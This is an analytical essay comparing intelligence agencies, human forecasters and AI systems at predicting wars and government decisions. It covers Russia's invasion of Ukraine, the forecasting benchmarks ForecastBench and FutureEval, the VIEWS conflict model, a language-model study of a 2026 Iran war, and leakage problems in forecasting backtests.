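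But a government can prepare without causing panic. Ukrainian military intelligence rented safe houses around Kyiv under cover of a training exercise, and Zaluzhnyi moved some units without permission the evening before the invasion. Ukraine still expected the main attack in the Donbas, and Russian forces outnumbered Ukrainian forces 12 to 1 in the north when the war began. Even a 20% chance of an attack on Kyiv would have justified stronger defenses there.

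### Germany and its intelligence chief

Bruno Kahl, who headed the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was ready to attack but had not decided to, and that thousands of scenarios were still possible. American officials had been saying much the same about Russia's readiness and the lack of a decision, but they gave more weight to the worst scenario. Kahl later said that the BND had been confident of a large-scale invasion two weeks before it came, but he reportedly told Burns shortly before the invasion that it was not going to happen.

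Kahl flew to Kyiv for talks late on February 23. By the time he landed, the American, British and Polish intelligence services had concluded that Russia had ordered an attack. Berlin told its remaining diplomats to leave by road that night. Kahl stayed because he had important meetings the next day, and Polish intelligence had to help get him out. He has since said that he knew the risks and went at Ukraine's request. The trip suggests that he didn't expect an attack within hours, but it doesn't prove what his analysts had written about the coming weeks.

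Some experts in Germany did better using public evidence. On December 21, Gustav Gressel wrote for a Berlin think tank, the Zentrum Liberale Moderne, that the American estimates looked accurate, that Russia could launch a large-scale invasion in January or February, and that Moscow was underestimating Ukraine's will to resist. Others saw the danger but underestimated its scale. On December 16, Dumitru Minzarari of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs warned of a Russian attack but called the risk of a large-scale conventional invasion very small. In late January, his colleague Margarete Klein thought an open invasion of the Donbas was most likely.

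### How public forecasts moved

Forecasting websites recorded probabilities at the time, so they are a better guide to what people could infer without secret sources than some companies' later claims that their AI predicted the invasion. The table uses dated figures for Metaculus, a site that combines the probabilities of many users, from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) and Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting*. It also includes probabilities that one forecaster, Clay Graubard, recalled two months after the invasion in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022).

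| Date | Days before the invasion | Metaculus users | Clay Graubard |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12 | 74 | 35% | |
| January 1 | 54 | | 62% |
| January 18 | 37 | 52% | |
| Start of February | about 23 | 44–49% | 88% |
| February 12 | 12 | 65% | over 90% |
| February 19 | 5 | 75% | over 90% |
| February 22 | 2 | 89% | 99% |

Other forecasters were slower. Users of a rival site, Manifold, gave an invasion a 36% chance on February 14 and barely 50% by the time it began. According to *What we don't know about war and peace* (2022), the superforecasters went from predicting peace to narrowly predicting war only around the middle of February. One of them, Robert de Neufville, admitted in the same interview as Graubard that in January he had thought an invasion probably wouldn't happen because it didn't make sense. A good record may even have made forecasters more cautious. *900 Forecasters on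 Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine* reported that the median forecast on Metaculus was 79% around February 18, but a version that gave more weight to users with better records was 65%.

One weakness of these forecasts as evidence of what outsiders could foresee is that they answered an easier question than the one facing Kyiv. Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade any new Ukrainian territory, so a small advance in the Donbas would have counted. As late as February 11, its users gave only about an 8% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv that year.

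The forecasters also had American intelligence to draw on. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) opened on December 10 with a summary of an intelligence report that Russia might invade with 175,000 troops. The Metaculus question opened a day later. *The Washington Post* had published the report about a week earlier, so the crowds were partly deciding how far to trust American intelligence.

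Finally, this was one event. Graubard was impressive, and he says he spent eight or nine hours a day on the question toward the end, but among hundreds of forecasters somebody was bound to look prescient. The crowd's record was mediocre. It scored −6.1 on Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021), where always saying 50% would score 0. Still, 50% is a very high probability for an invasion, and a government that had acted on it in mid-January would have had five weeks to prepare.

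In December, an outsider could fairly have put the chance of some kind of invasion at about a third, and of an attack on Kyiv at 10 or 20%. By mid-February, with the blood supplies in place and American diplomats leaving Kyiv, a low figure for an invasion was hard to defend. The French and German services had less excuse than the public, since they had also received months of classified briefings. On the evening before the invasion, they accepted only that some military action was possible, and still rejected the idea of a full-scale attack on Kyiv.

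### The forecast of a quick Russian victory

The officials who foresaw the invasion also expected it to succeed, at least at first. Haines recalled thinking that Russia would take Kyiv in a couple of weeks. A senior Ukrainian official remembered hearing that his country would last four or five days. On the first day of the war, Metaculus users also gave as much as a 90% chance that Kyiv would fall by April 1. Their forecast was down to 69% on February 28 and 14% on March 14, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reported it at 2% a week later. Kyiv never fell, so the 90% forecast had a Brier score of 0.81, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

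People who correctly predicted the invasion often misjudged Ukraine's resistance, and vice versa. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Edward Luttwak, a military strategist who argued that Ukraine would be very hard to conquer and that Putin was therefore too smart to try. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, correctly predicted the invasion but wrongly expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse within a week.

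Predicting whether Putin would invade requires different information from predicting how the war would go. Suppose he would invade if he thought his chance of a quick victory was above 60%, and he put it at 90% when it was really 20%. His decision depends on the 90%, which intercepted Russian plans reveal, but the likely course of the war depends on the 20%. The Americans relied too much on Russia's own estimates and used something like the 90% for both predictions, so they were right about the decision and wrong about the war. The French and Germans had a better idea of the 20%, but they also used it to predict Putin's decision and wrongly concluded that he wouldn't invade.

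Even someone who knew Putin's whole plan could not have known how the war would go, because Putin didn't know either. The outcome depended on how millions of Ukrainians would behave, whether Zelensky would stay in Kyiv, and a close battle at Hostomel. But bad luck does not explain all of the error. Officers throughout the Russian army had exaggerated its strength in their reports, and an American official regretted not having a Russian general on the payroll who would admit it. Analysts could also have judged Ukraine's army by its eight years of fighting in the Donbas. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion and What They're Still Missing* describes a study that found the same overconfidence among outside experts, who grossly overrated Russia and underrated Ukraine. A perfect analyst might have given Kyiv an even chance of holding out.

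The mistake affected policy before the war started. In November 2021 Ukraine's new defense minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, visited the Pentagon. He doubted that Russia would invade, but he could see the Americans were sure of it, so he asked them for more and better weapons, and they turned him down. Reznikov compared Ukraine to a neighbor with three days to live, whom people pity but don't give expensive medicines.

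## Whether AI forecasters and the best humans have met a common limit

The Metaculus users who gave Russia's invasion about a one-in-three chance in December 2021 were relying on public news. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on the main public tests. One possible explanation is that both have reached the same limit, and that most of the remaining error is due to chance. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think trained people are already close to the "irreducible error". If they are right, governments shouldn't expect much more accuracy from better models.

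### How the comparisons work

On ForecastBench, each AI system answers 500 yes-or-no questions a round. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events, and half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A dataset question can call for up to eight forecasts, each for a different date. For a market question, forecasters can see the probability that the site gave about ten days before their forecasts are due. The human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered a single round in July 2024.

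ForecastBench turns the Brier score into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. On market questions, it first adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score. This lets researchers compare an AI system in 2026 with people who answered different questions in 2024 by how far each beat the market.

On FutureEval, which Metaculus runs, people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site, forecast 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could talk to each other. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' answers. The questions all resolved between January and May, and included how many cars Tesla would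 deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public.

Metaculus then combines the Pros' forecasts and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the other questions. If the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of −20 means that the Pros gave about 22% more probability to what happened, for example 61% instead of 50%.

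The Metaculus Cup is a public forecasting contest with about fifty questions a season, such as whether the United States would attack Iran. It has hundreds of entrants, so luck matters more in who finishes first than in a comparison of averages.

### From a clear human lead to a rough tie

The best human forecasters were well ahead of AI in 2025. Metaculus found that each of its ten Pros beat all 96 bots in the second quarter. On ForecastBench that October, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that matched the superforecasters, but the test used questions whose answers were already known. Metaculus distrusted such tests because a web search can return pages written after the event.

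The gap on FutureEval then closed quickly.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

Metaculus's Ben Wilson reported the spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (September 2026) and the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The summer interval in the table is derived from his p-value of 0.935. It is wide enough that the test could have missed a true five-point advantage for the Pros, a quarter of their lead in 2025. Individual Pros also took the top four places that summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The best people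 may still be slightly better than the best single bots.

Superforecasters still led AI systems on ForecastBench's market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up overall, and that one, from Cassi AI, had passed the superforecasters on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of seeing an overall human lead at least as large as the one observed. For the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, that chance was about 15%, which is weaker support for a tie.

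The Forecasting Research Institute warned that comparing new AI systems with forecasts from 2024 gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the comparison, made the same complaint more sharply in *Not So Fast*. It is right that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, which they mostly didn't do for ForecastBench. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had earlier complained that the comparison was unfair to AI, because a single system had to compete with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. That applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models. Beating the market by a given margin may also be harder than it was in 2024, because AI systems now trade on prediction markets and correct some of the markets'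 mistakes.

In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading by August 20 and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places when the season ended in September. No AI had won before. De Neufville, a superforecaster, now works with Preseen, but he still calls such results "more like exhibition results" than a strict test.

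### Whether AI systems copy the market

A system that repeats the market price gets most of the crowd's accuracy without forecasting anything itself. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 423,396 forecasts and found that 442 of 527 entrants scored significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. None beat that price by more than chance might produce among 527 tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entrants, because the price they had seen was about ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077. Many of the entrants were also models from 2024 and 2025.

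Another of Dominus's comparisons is harder to dismiss. Without the market price, the benchmark's own simple systems scored 51.5 on the index, barely better than always saying 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by simply repeating it. So most of their accuracy came from the market price, and their departures from it made them less accurate overall.

Copying can't account for the best scores, though. In August Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, both well above 70.9. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Dominus takes these two results seriously because both had been singled out by other people before the analysis, so they weren't just the luckiest of 527.

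The institute told Dominus that it scores entrants against the newer price because they have tools to find current information. It had already published how much the prices help, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Dominus mainly objects to people repeating the July result without its caveats.

A stricter test is whether a forecast adds information to the market price. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) statistically combined forecasts with market prices over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026. Adding the models' forecasts raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%, while adding the superforecasters' raised it by about 9%, though the second figure comes from only 56 questions. Newer models did no better than older ones. These results seem to contradict the July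 finding, but they mostly concern models answering from a prompt. Company-built systems that do their own research added slightly more, although Vaticinus considers that evidence fragile.

The objection has less force against FutureEval, where bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, though they could still look up market prices elsewhere. In a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, which Good Judgment summarizes, an AI system did as well as the market, but its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. The result would have been much more impressive if the system had identified when those prices were wrong.

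### What a tie could mean

If AI forecasters and the best humans really are tied, both may have reached the limit set by chance, as Kapoor and Narayanan expected. Or both may be limited because they read the same public news and can't see what governments hide. In that case, the limit comes from the information available to them rather than from chance in politics.

Another explanation is that AI and human forecasters work in much the same way. Models learn from human writing, and their builders instruct them to copy good human forecasters. In its standard prompt, Metaculus reminds the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Human forecasters also use AI. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which help from an AI assistant made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate, so some of the human forecasters' accuracy in 2026 may come from AI.

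The tie may instead be an accident of timing. If AI forecasters are overtaking the best humans, the two will be equally accurate at some point, and a test held then would find no difference between them.

| If the tie comes from | Better models would | A forecaster with inside information would | At longer horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Hardly improve | Do no better | Both fall back toward the base rate |
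| Shared public information | Improve only by finding new facts | Beat both | The insider's lead shrinks, because leaders have decided less |
| Shared methods | Improve once someone finds a better method | Do better, but repeat some of the same mistakes | Both make the same mistakes, and learn of them too late to correct them |
| Timing | Pass the best people | (No clear prediction) | AI may lead at some horizons and trail at others |

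We can check whether AI forecasters and the best humans have reached a common limit by comparing their forecasts on each question. If both had reached it, both would give the true chances, so they would agree on every question as well as have the same average score.

The FutureEval teams disagreed. The interval for spring 2026 implies that their scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question, as when one team gives 60% to what happens and the other 50%. So at least one team could still have improved, or each knew things the other didn't, in which case a forecaster who knew all of them would have beaten both teams.

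However, this disagreement shows only a little room for improvement. If two equally accurate forecasters are typically ten percentage points apart, averaging their forecasts lowers the Brier score by 0.0025. The superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench was 0.017, about seven times as large.

Perfect agreement between AI forecasters and the best humans wouldn't have proved that they had reached a limit either. Vaticinus cites research showing that as models improve, their forecasts move closer to the human consensus. This would happen if both were approaching the true chances, but also if they shared the same mistakes.

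### Which predictions anyone has checked

AI forecasters' progress didn't visibly slow as they approached the human level. In October 2025, the trend on ForecastBench pointed to a tie with superforecasters in November 2026, and the institute that runs it announced a probable tie in July 2026. The change on FutureEval from spring to summer 2026 was too small to show whether progress had continued or reached a plateau. Astral Codex Ten expects another year of results to be informative and two years to be decisive, which seems reasonable.

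Some of the remaining error clearly comes from a lack of skill rather than chance. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. The bots in each pair differed only in how long the model reasoned, and the one that reasoned longer always won. None of these bots was in the overall top ten, so the result shows a lack of skill in ordinary bots, not necessarily in the best ones. But even the better systems have faults that software engineers can work on. De Neufville writes that they sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much, or can't open web pages that people can read.

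Models can sometimes beat the public market price, so that price isn't the limit either. In *TimeSeek* (2026), seven of ten models with web search beat the market on questions priced near 50%. When Claude strongly disagreed with the market, it was closer to the truth in 81% of 68 cases on these questions, but in only 20% of 81 cases on questions the market priced as nearly settled. So a good model can improve on the crowd's forecast when the crowd is unsure, but would often do better to defer to the crowd when it is confident.

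Human forecasters can beat the market price too. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that, on the day before the US midterm elections in November 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 Senate races, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket. Those scores assume that Democrats won Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters were ahead either way. This is modest evidence, because Senate races tend to swing together. The superforecasters gave Democrats a better chance than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three.

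None of these comparisons includes forecasters with access to secret information, so we can't tell from them whether AI forecasters and the best humans tie because of chance in the events themselves or because of the limits of public news. The closest thing to a test is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In late 2021, the CIA's director expected an invasion, while the Metaculus crowd gave it a 35% chance. This suggests that much of the crowd's uncertainty came from missing information. But this is one case, and classified briefings didn't persuade the French and German intelligence services.

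An intelligence agency could test for a common limit by having the same AI system answer the same questions both with and without the agency's secret files. If the files made no difference over several hundred questions, they contained little that could improve the forecasts. A large difference would show that AI and the best human forecasters had tied on public information because they lacked the same facts.

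The tie applies mainly to forecasts made a few days to a few months ahead. FutureEval's spring questions had all resolved within five months of the season's start. The Cassi entry that Dominus examined is dated May 10, so by the July announcement it could have been scored only on questions that had resolved within about two months. These results can't establish whether people and AI are also equally accurate a year ahead.

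It is easy to find forecasters who agree about the distant future, but hard to judge what their agreement means. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasting services for the probability that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts for another 14 years, so we can't yet tell whether all three are right or all three overlooked the same thing.

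Crowds of forecasters have a longer record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions with horizons from hours to years. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often things happened, but they were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. Forecasters can learn to correct a consistent bias, so in those areas the crowds had not reached a limit set by chance.

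### How many of the questions concern governments' decisions

For strategic warning, the results that matter are those on questions about what governments will decide. Neither benchmark's published results give the share of questions that are of this kind. On ForecastBench it is probably well under half, since dataset questions make up half of every round and mostly concern prices, statistics and counts of events. A few of those data series, such as central banks' interest rates, depend on official decisions. Many market questions also have nothing to do with governments, such as one Good Judgment mentions on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

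Metaculus lists 17 subjects for its spring questions, including geopolitics, elections, sports and cryptocurrencies, but does not say how many questions each had. One of its five example questions was about a government's decision (whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1). That decision differs from the ones warning analysts care about most, because the US government had no need to surprise anyone.

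Many of the questions were also easy. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where competent forecasters will all get similar scores. People and AI could therefore tie overall but differ on the hard questions. On FutureEval in the spring, the bots beat the Pros by 3.5 points on questions with numeric answers but trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions, the form that most warning questions take. Metaculus cautions that these samples are small.

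The sample of government decisions would be even smaller. If one in ten of the 99 shared questions concerned such a decision, and scores varied as much as they did overall, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 13 points. A ten-point lead for the Pros on these questions, half their overall lead in 2025, might therefore have gone undetected.

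## How AI has done on wars and leaders' decisions

The general forecasting benchmarks contain too few questions about governments' decisions to show how well AI predicts them. Researchers have tested AI more directly on armed conflict, mostly with statistical models that are older and simpler than language models.

### Why continuing wars are easier to predict than new ones

The best-known public model is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. Every month it forecasts how many people will die in conflicts that involve a government, from one to 36 months ahead, according to PRIO's *VIEWS* page. It makes forecasts for countries worldwide and, in Africa and the Middle East, for map squares about 55 kilometers across.

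Its inputs include past deaths in and around each place, population, infant mortality, type of government and the topics of news reports. By 2022 or so, it was training on 535 million data points, covering more than 250 variables and over 30 years, according to OECD OPSI, which tracks innovation in government. Most of the monthly death counts it has to predict are zero. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at 87% for countries and 99% for map squares.

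VIEWS is good at telling violent places from peaceful ones. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) lists an AUC of 0.95 for the full system from 2015 to 2017. A bare version without any record of past fighting had an AUC of 0.63, and adding that record raised it to 0.89. So about four-fifths of the full system's improvement over the bare version came from knowing where people had already been fighting.

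When violence is this rare, a system with an AUC of 0.95 can still raise mostly false alarms. If ten squares in every thousand see fighting, it might catch eight of them and also flag about 70 quiet ones. The full system's average precision (the share of alarms that prove right, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds) was only 0.28. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. Its forecast looked like a smoothed version of the previous year's deaths.

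Predicting no change works well because wars tend to last. Suppose ten of 100 countries are at war, each war has a 95% chance of continuing next month, and each peaceful country has a 0.5% chance of a new one. Someone who repeats this month's list of wars will name about 95% of next month's wars but miss every new one.

Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, showed the same contrast in slides from a 2023 talk. When the model forecast 300 to 1,000 deaths in a country over the next 12 months, more than 100 people died every time. When it forecast three to ten, the median was one death. Hegre (2023) called forecasting the start of a conflict "very hard". *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) similarly concludes that existing systems predict "conflict statics" well but not changes such as outbreaks, escalation and peace.

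Better algorithms have improved conflict forecasts less than one might hope. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. For the next competition, 13 teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the period began. As of February 2025, according to PRIO, the leader was Conflictology, a simple benchmark that uses the deaths from the previous 12 months as its forecast (*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, 2025).

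The choice of measure matters, though. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) finds that both VIEWS and a newer model easily beat a rule that predicts no change on most measures, but not on the Brier score, where forecasters who seldom predict rare events can still score well. The newer model uses only patterns of past violence, yet it has higher average precision than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used political and economic data.

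These forecasts can help an aid agency decide where to keep food and doctors, but they are less useful to a government that wants to know when the level of violence will change. For 2020 to 2022, VIEWS forecast that Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo would stay about as violent as before, and Hegre (2020) saw some signs of lower risk in Mozambique. The insurgency in northern Mozambique then got much worse, and in March 2021 insurgents overran the town of Palma.

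### Wars between great powers leave almost no data

The training data for the latest VIEWS competition ran from 1990 to 2017. No two great powers fought a war with each other in those years, so a statistical model can't learn from the data what comes before such a war.

Going further back hardly helps. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea until 1953, and there has been no war between great powers in the 73 years since. If the risk had been 4% every year, there would still have been a 5% chance of no such war in that time. The record therefore fits an annual risk close to zero, but it doesn't rule out one of 4%, which amounts to about one chance in three over a decade. Splitting the years into months, or the world into pairs of countries, doesn't help because it adds observations without adding any wars.

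Counting all wars between states gives more cases. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) describes a count of conflict-related news for every country and week since 1902. Such news usually increased well before an interstate war and gave earlier warning than existing models, even after allowing for military spending and type of government. This suggests that public information contains useful signs of war. A language model can read the articles instead of counting them. But the news partly repeats governments' own warnings, as it did before the invasion of Ukraine.

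### Five language models in the first week of a war

Language models depend less on precedents than statistical models do, so they may do better on a new war. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five language models on the war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. All five had finished training before the war, so they couldn't have memorized what happened.

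The researchers chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which events had struck them most. For each moment, they gave every model the same articles from 12 news outlets, all dated before that moment. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and they dropped the oldest when it got too big. They asked three to five questions at each moment, 42 in all, and each model answered each question once with a probability. They counted an event as having happened if it had occurred by the time they wrote the paper, which is dated March 18, so every question had at least a week to resolve.

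The score is 1 minus the average gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster gets 1 and one who always says 50% gets 0.50. The models averaged 0.72, so their probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average.

| Subject | Questions | Average score | Question the models did worst on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | Would Washington put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force? (0.48) |
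| Escalation thresholds | 13 | 0.67 | Would Iran quit its nuclear non-proliferation commitments? (0.18) |
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 | Would international navies escort merchant ships? (0.34) |
| Political signaling | 7 | 0.67 | Would bodies such as the EU or UN push for talks? (0.33) |

Li and colleagues conclude that models are more reliable on economic effects than on ambiguous political intentions. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Some of the economic questions were very easy, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. Dropping the one question about Iran's nuclear commitments would raise the average on escalation thresholds from 0.67 to about 0.72.

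As in the earlier Assad example, this scoring method rewards forecasters for sounding surer than they are, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold models may benefit. Brier scores, which square the errors, don't reward exaggeration. Calculated from the paper's question-by-question results, they range from about 0.11 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to 0.17 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, where lower is better and always saying 50% would score 0.25. GPT-5.4 comes last on both measures, so its caution doesn't fully explain its poor result.

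Beating a coin toss shows little skill when a war is spreading quickly. A forecaster who simply put 90% on whichever answer meant more fighting would have been right on about 11 of the 13 questions about the outbreak and scored about 0.78, higher than the models' 0.74.

The models' worst mistakes also came from expecting too much escalation. All five gave at least a 66% chance that Iran would abandon its non-proliferation commitments, and it hadn't done so by mid-March. But the question had no deadline. A 5% chance each week adds up to about 10% over two weeks and 93% over a year, so a model that gave 85% may have been forecasting over a longer period than the one the researchers scored.

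On February 27, the researchers asked the models whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory, which was the question most like strategic warning. The models gave probabilities of 75 to 90%, and the strikes came the next day. The models were right, but by then the United States had assembled its largest force in the region since 2003, and one article in the package quoted a source who put the chance of military action at 90%. A day's notice is tactical warning, and the study has no questions from the months before, when a forecast would have been most useful.

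The models' answers that day also didn't fit together well. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash each gave strikes a 75% chance, but when asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, they gave 60% and 65%, respectively. Both outcomes could be true for a while, but those probabilities are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent, giving 90% for strikes and 36% for putting sanctions or diplomacy first.

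The study covers only one war, and its questions are closely related. Once the fighting spread to the Gulf, it affected shipping, airspace, evacuations and gas prices together, so 42 questions provide much less evidence than 42 separate crises would. Li and colleagues published the models' answers, including longer forecasts that they didn't score, partly so that others could judge them later. On February 27, all the models expected a fairly quick and clean diplomatic solution. By March 6, most expected another four to eight weeks of heavy fighting or pressure before a fragile pause, and none predicted a world war.

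### How the answer gets into the test

Even this careful study seems to have let in some news from after its question dates. One question for February 28 was whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes. Claude's answer, which the paper prints in full, mentions Iranian missile attacks that had already hit American bases and names Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new supreme leader, though the paper dates his succession to March 3. Claude gave retaliation a 95% chance, and the other models 80 to 90%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers copied some articles from live web pages, which news outlets often update without changing the original date.

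Leakage occurs when a model has information from after the forecast's cutoff date. It can come through the news the model is given as well as through its training. It is a much bigger problem in backtests, where a model "forecasts" events that are already over and that it may have read about in training. Telling the model to forget those events doesn't reliably work, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models' inability to judge which of their knowledge dates from before the cutoff.

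Search engines also leak information about later events, even when they return only old pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. The results were full of American politics, although hardly anyone connected that date with politics until a crowd stormed the Capitol in 2021. Search engines rank old pages using what people have found important since.

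The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2030, and a researcher put that question in a test in 2023. The researcher needed a question with a known answer, and in 2023 the answer could only be known if it was yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2030. A clever model could work this out. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% of those in another.

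A faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score badly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull on the forecast toward the truth. If the model moves a fraction w of the way from its honest forecast to the outcome, its error shrinks to 1 − w of what it was, and its Brier score to (1 − w)². The share of the score that it wipes out is therefore

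1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would have given the invasion of Ukraine a 20% chance, for a Brier score of 0.64. If a vague memory of the invasion moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16, which removes three-quarters of the error.

The formula also implies that leakage matters most when an outcome surprised people at the time and was widely covered afterward. Memorizing an outcome that everyone expected improves a model's forecast little, and a model can't memorize an event that was barely in its training data. Famous surprise attacks meet both conditions, so they are among the worst events to use in a backtest.

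Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training ended. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is uninformative. They ran it on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after training ended, and it still flagged four of them for leakage. Scores fall over time even without leakage, because training data reveals more about the weeks just after training than about later months. More reliable methods test for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or compare the model with an older one trained before the outcomes were known. Using such methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious, so a backtest can still be useful if researchers can check it reliably.

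Statistical models are easier to backtest because their makers know exactly which data they used. Hegre found that the forecasts VIEWS published from July 2018 to December 2019 compared well with its earlier tests on 2015 to 2017.

### Claims of successful warning

Some of the most striking claims for AI warning come from companies and the military. To judge such a claim, we need to know whether anyone recorded the forecast before the event, how often the system raised false alarms, and how common such events were.

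Rhombus Power, an American company, used AI to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Balakrishnan and colleagues call its predictions "reportedly accurate" and treat them as a sign of what AI could do for warning, but they don't give the probabilities, the dates or the number of false alarms. Russia's earlier build-up in the spring of 2021 would be a good test because no invasion followed. If the system raised much the same alarm that April, it was right once in two tries. A low probability in April and a high one in the fall would be much more impressive.

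Balakrishnan and colleagues also mention Raven Sentry, which the US military used to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Its task was very different, because the Taliban attacked constantly. If insurgents attack a district in 60% of weeks, someone who issues warnings at random will be right 60% of the time. So a high success rate for Raven Sentry would mean little unless we also knew how often the Taliban attacked the places it watched. Predicting the next attack in a long war is also closer to what VIEWS does well than to predicting a new war. Warning of the next attack can still be useful, because even a day's notice can save soldiers' lives.

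Anadyr Horizon, which simulates governments and their leaders, makes the boldest claims. It says its system anticipated the "core escalation dynamics" of Russia's invasion 75 days ahead, according to BriefGlance's *AI's Crystal Ball* (2026). That would have been December 11, 2021, about a week after *The Washington Post* published the American warning. The claim is also too vague to score, since a simulation could get the "escalation dynamics" right and still end in a negotiated withdrawal. The company says these results came from controlled simulations. If it ran them after the invasion, they were a backtest on one of the most heavily reported surprises of the decade.

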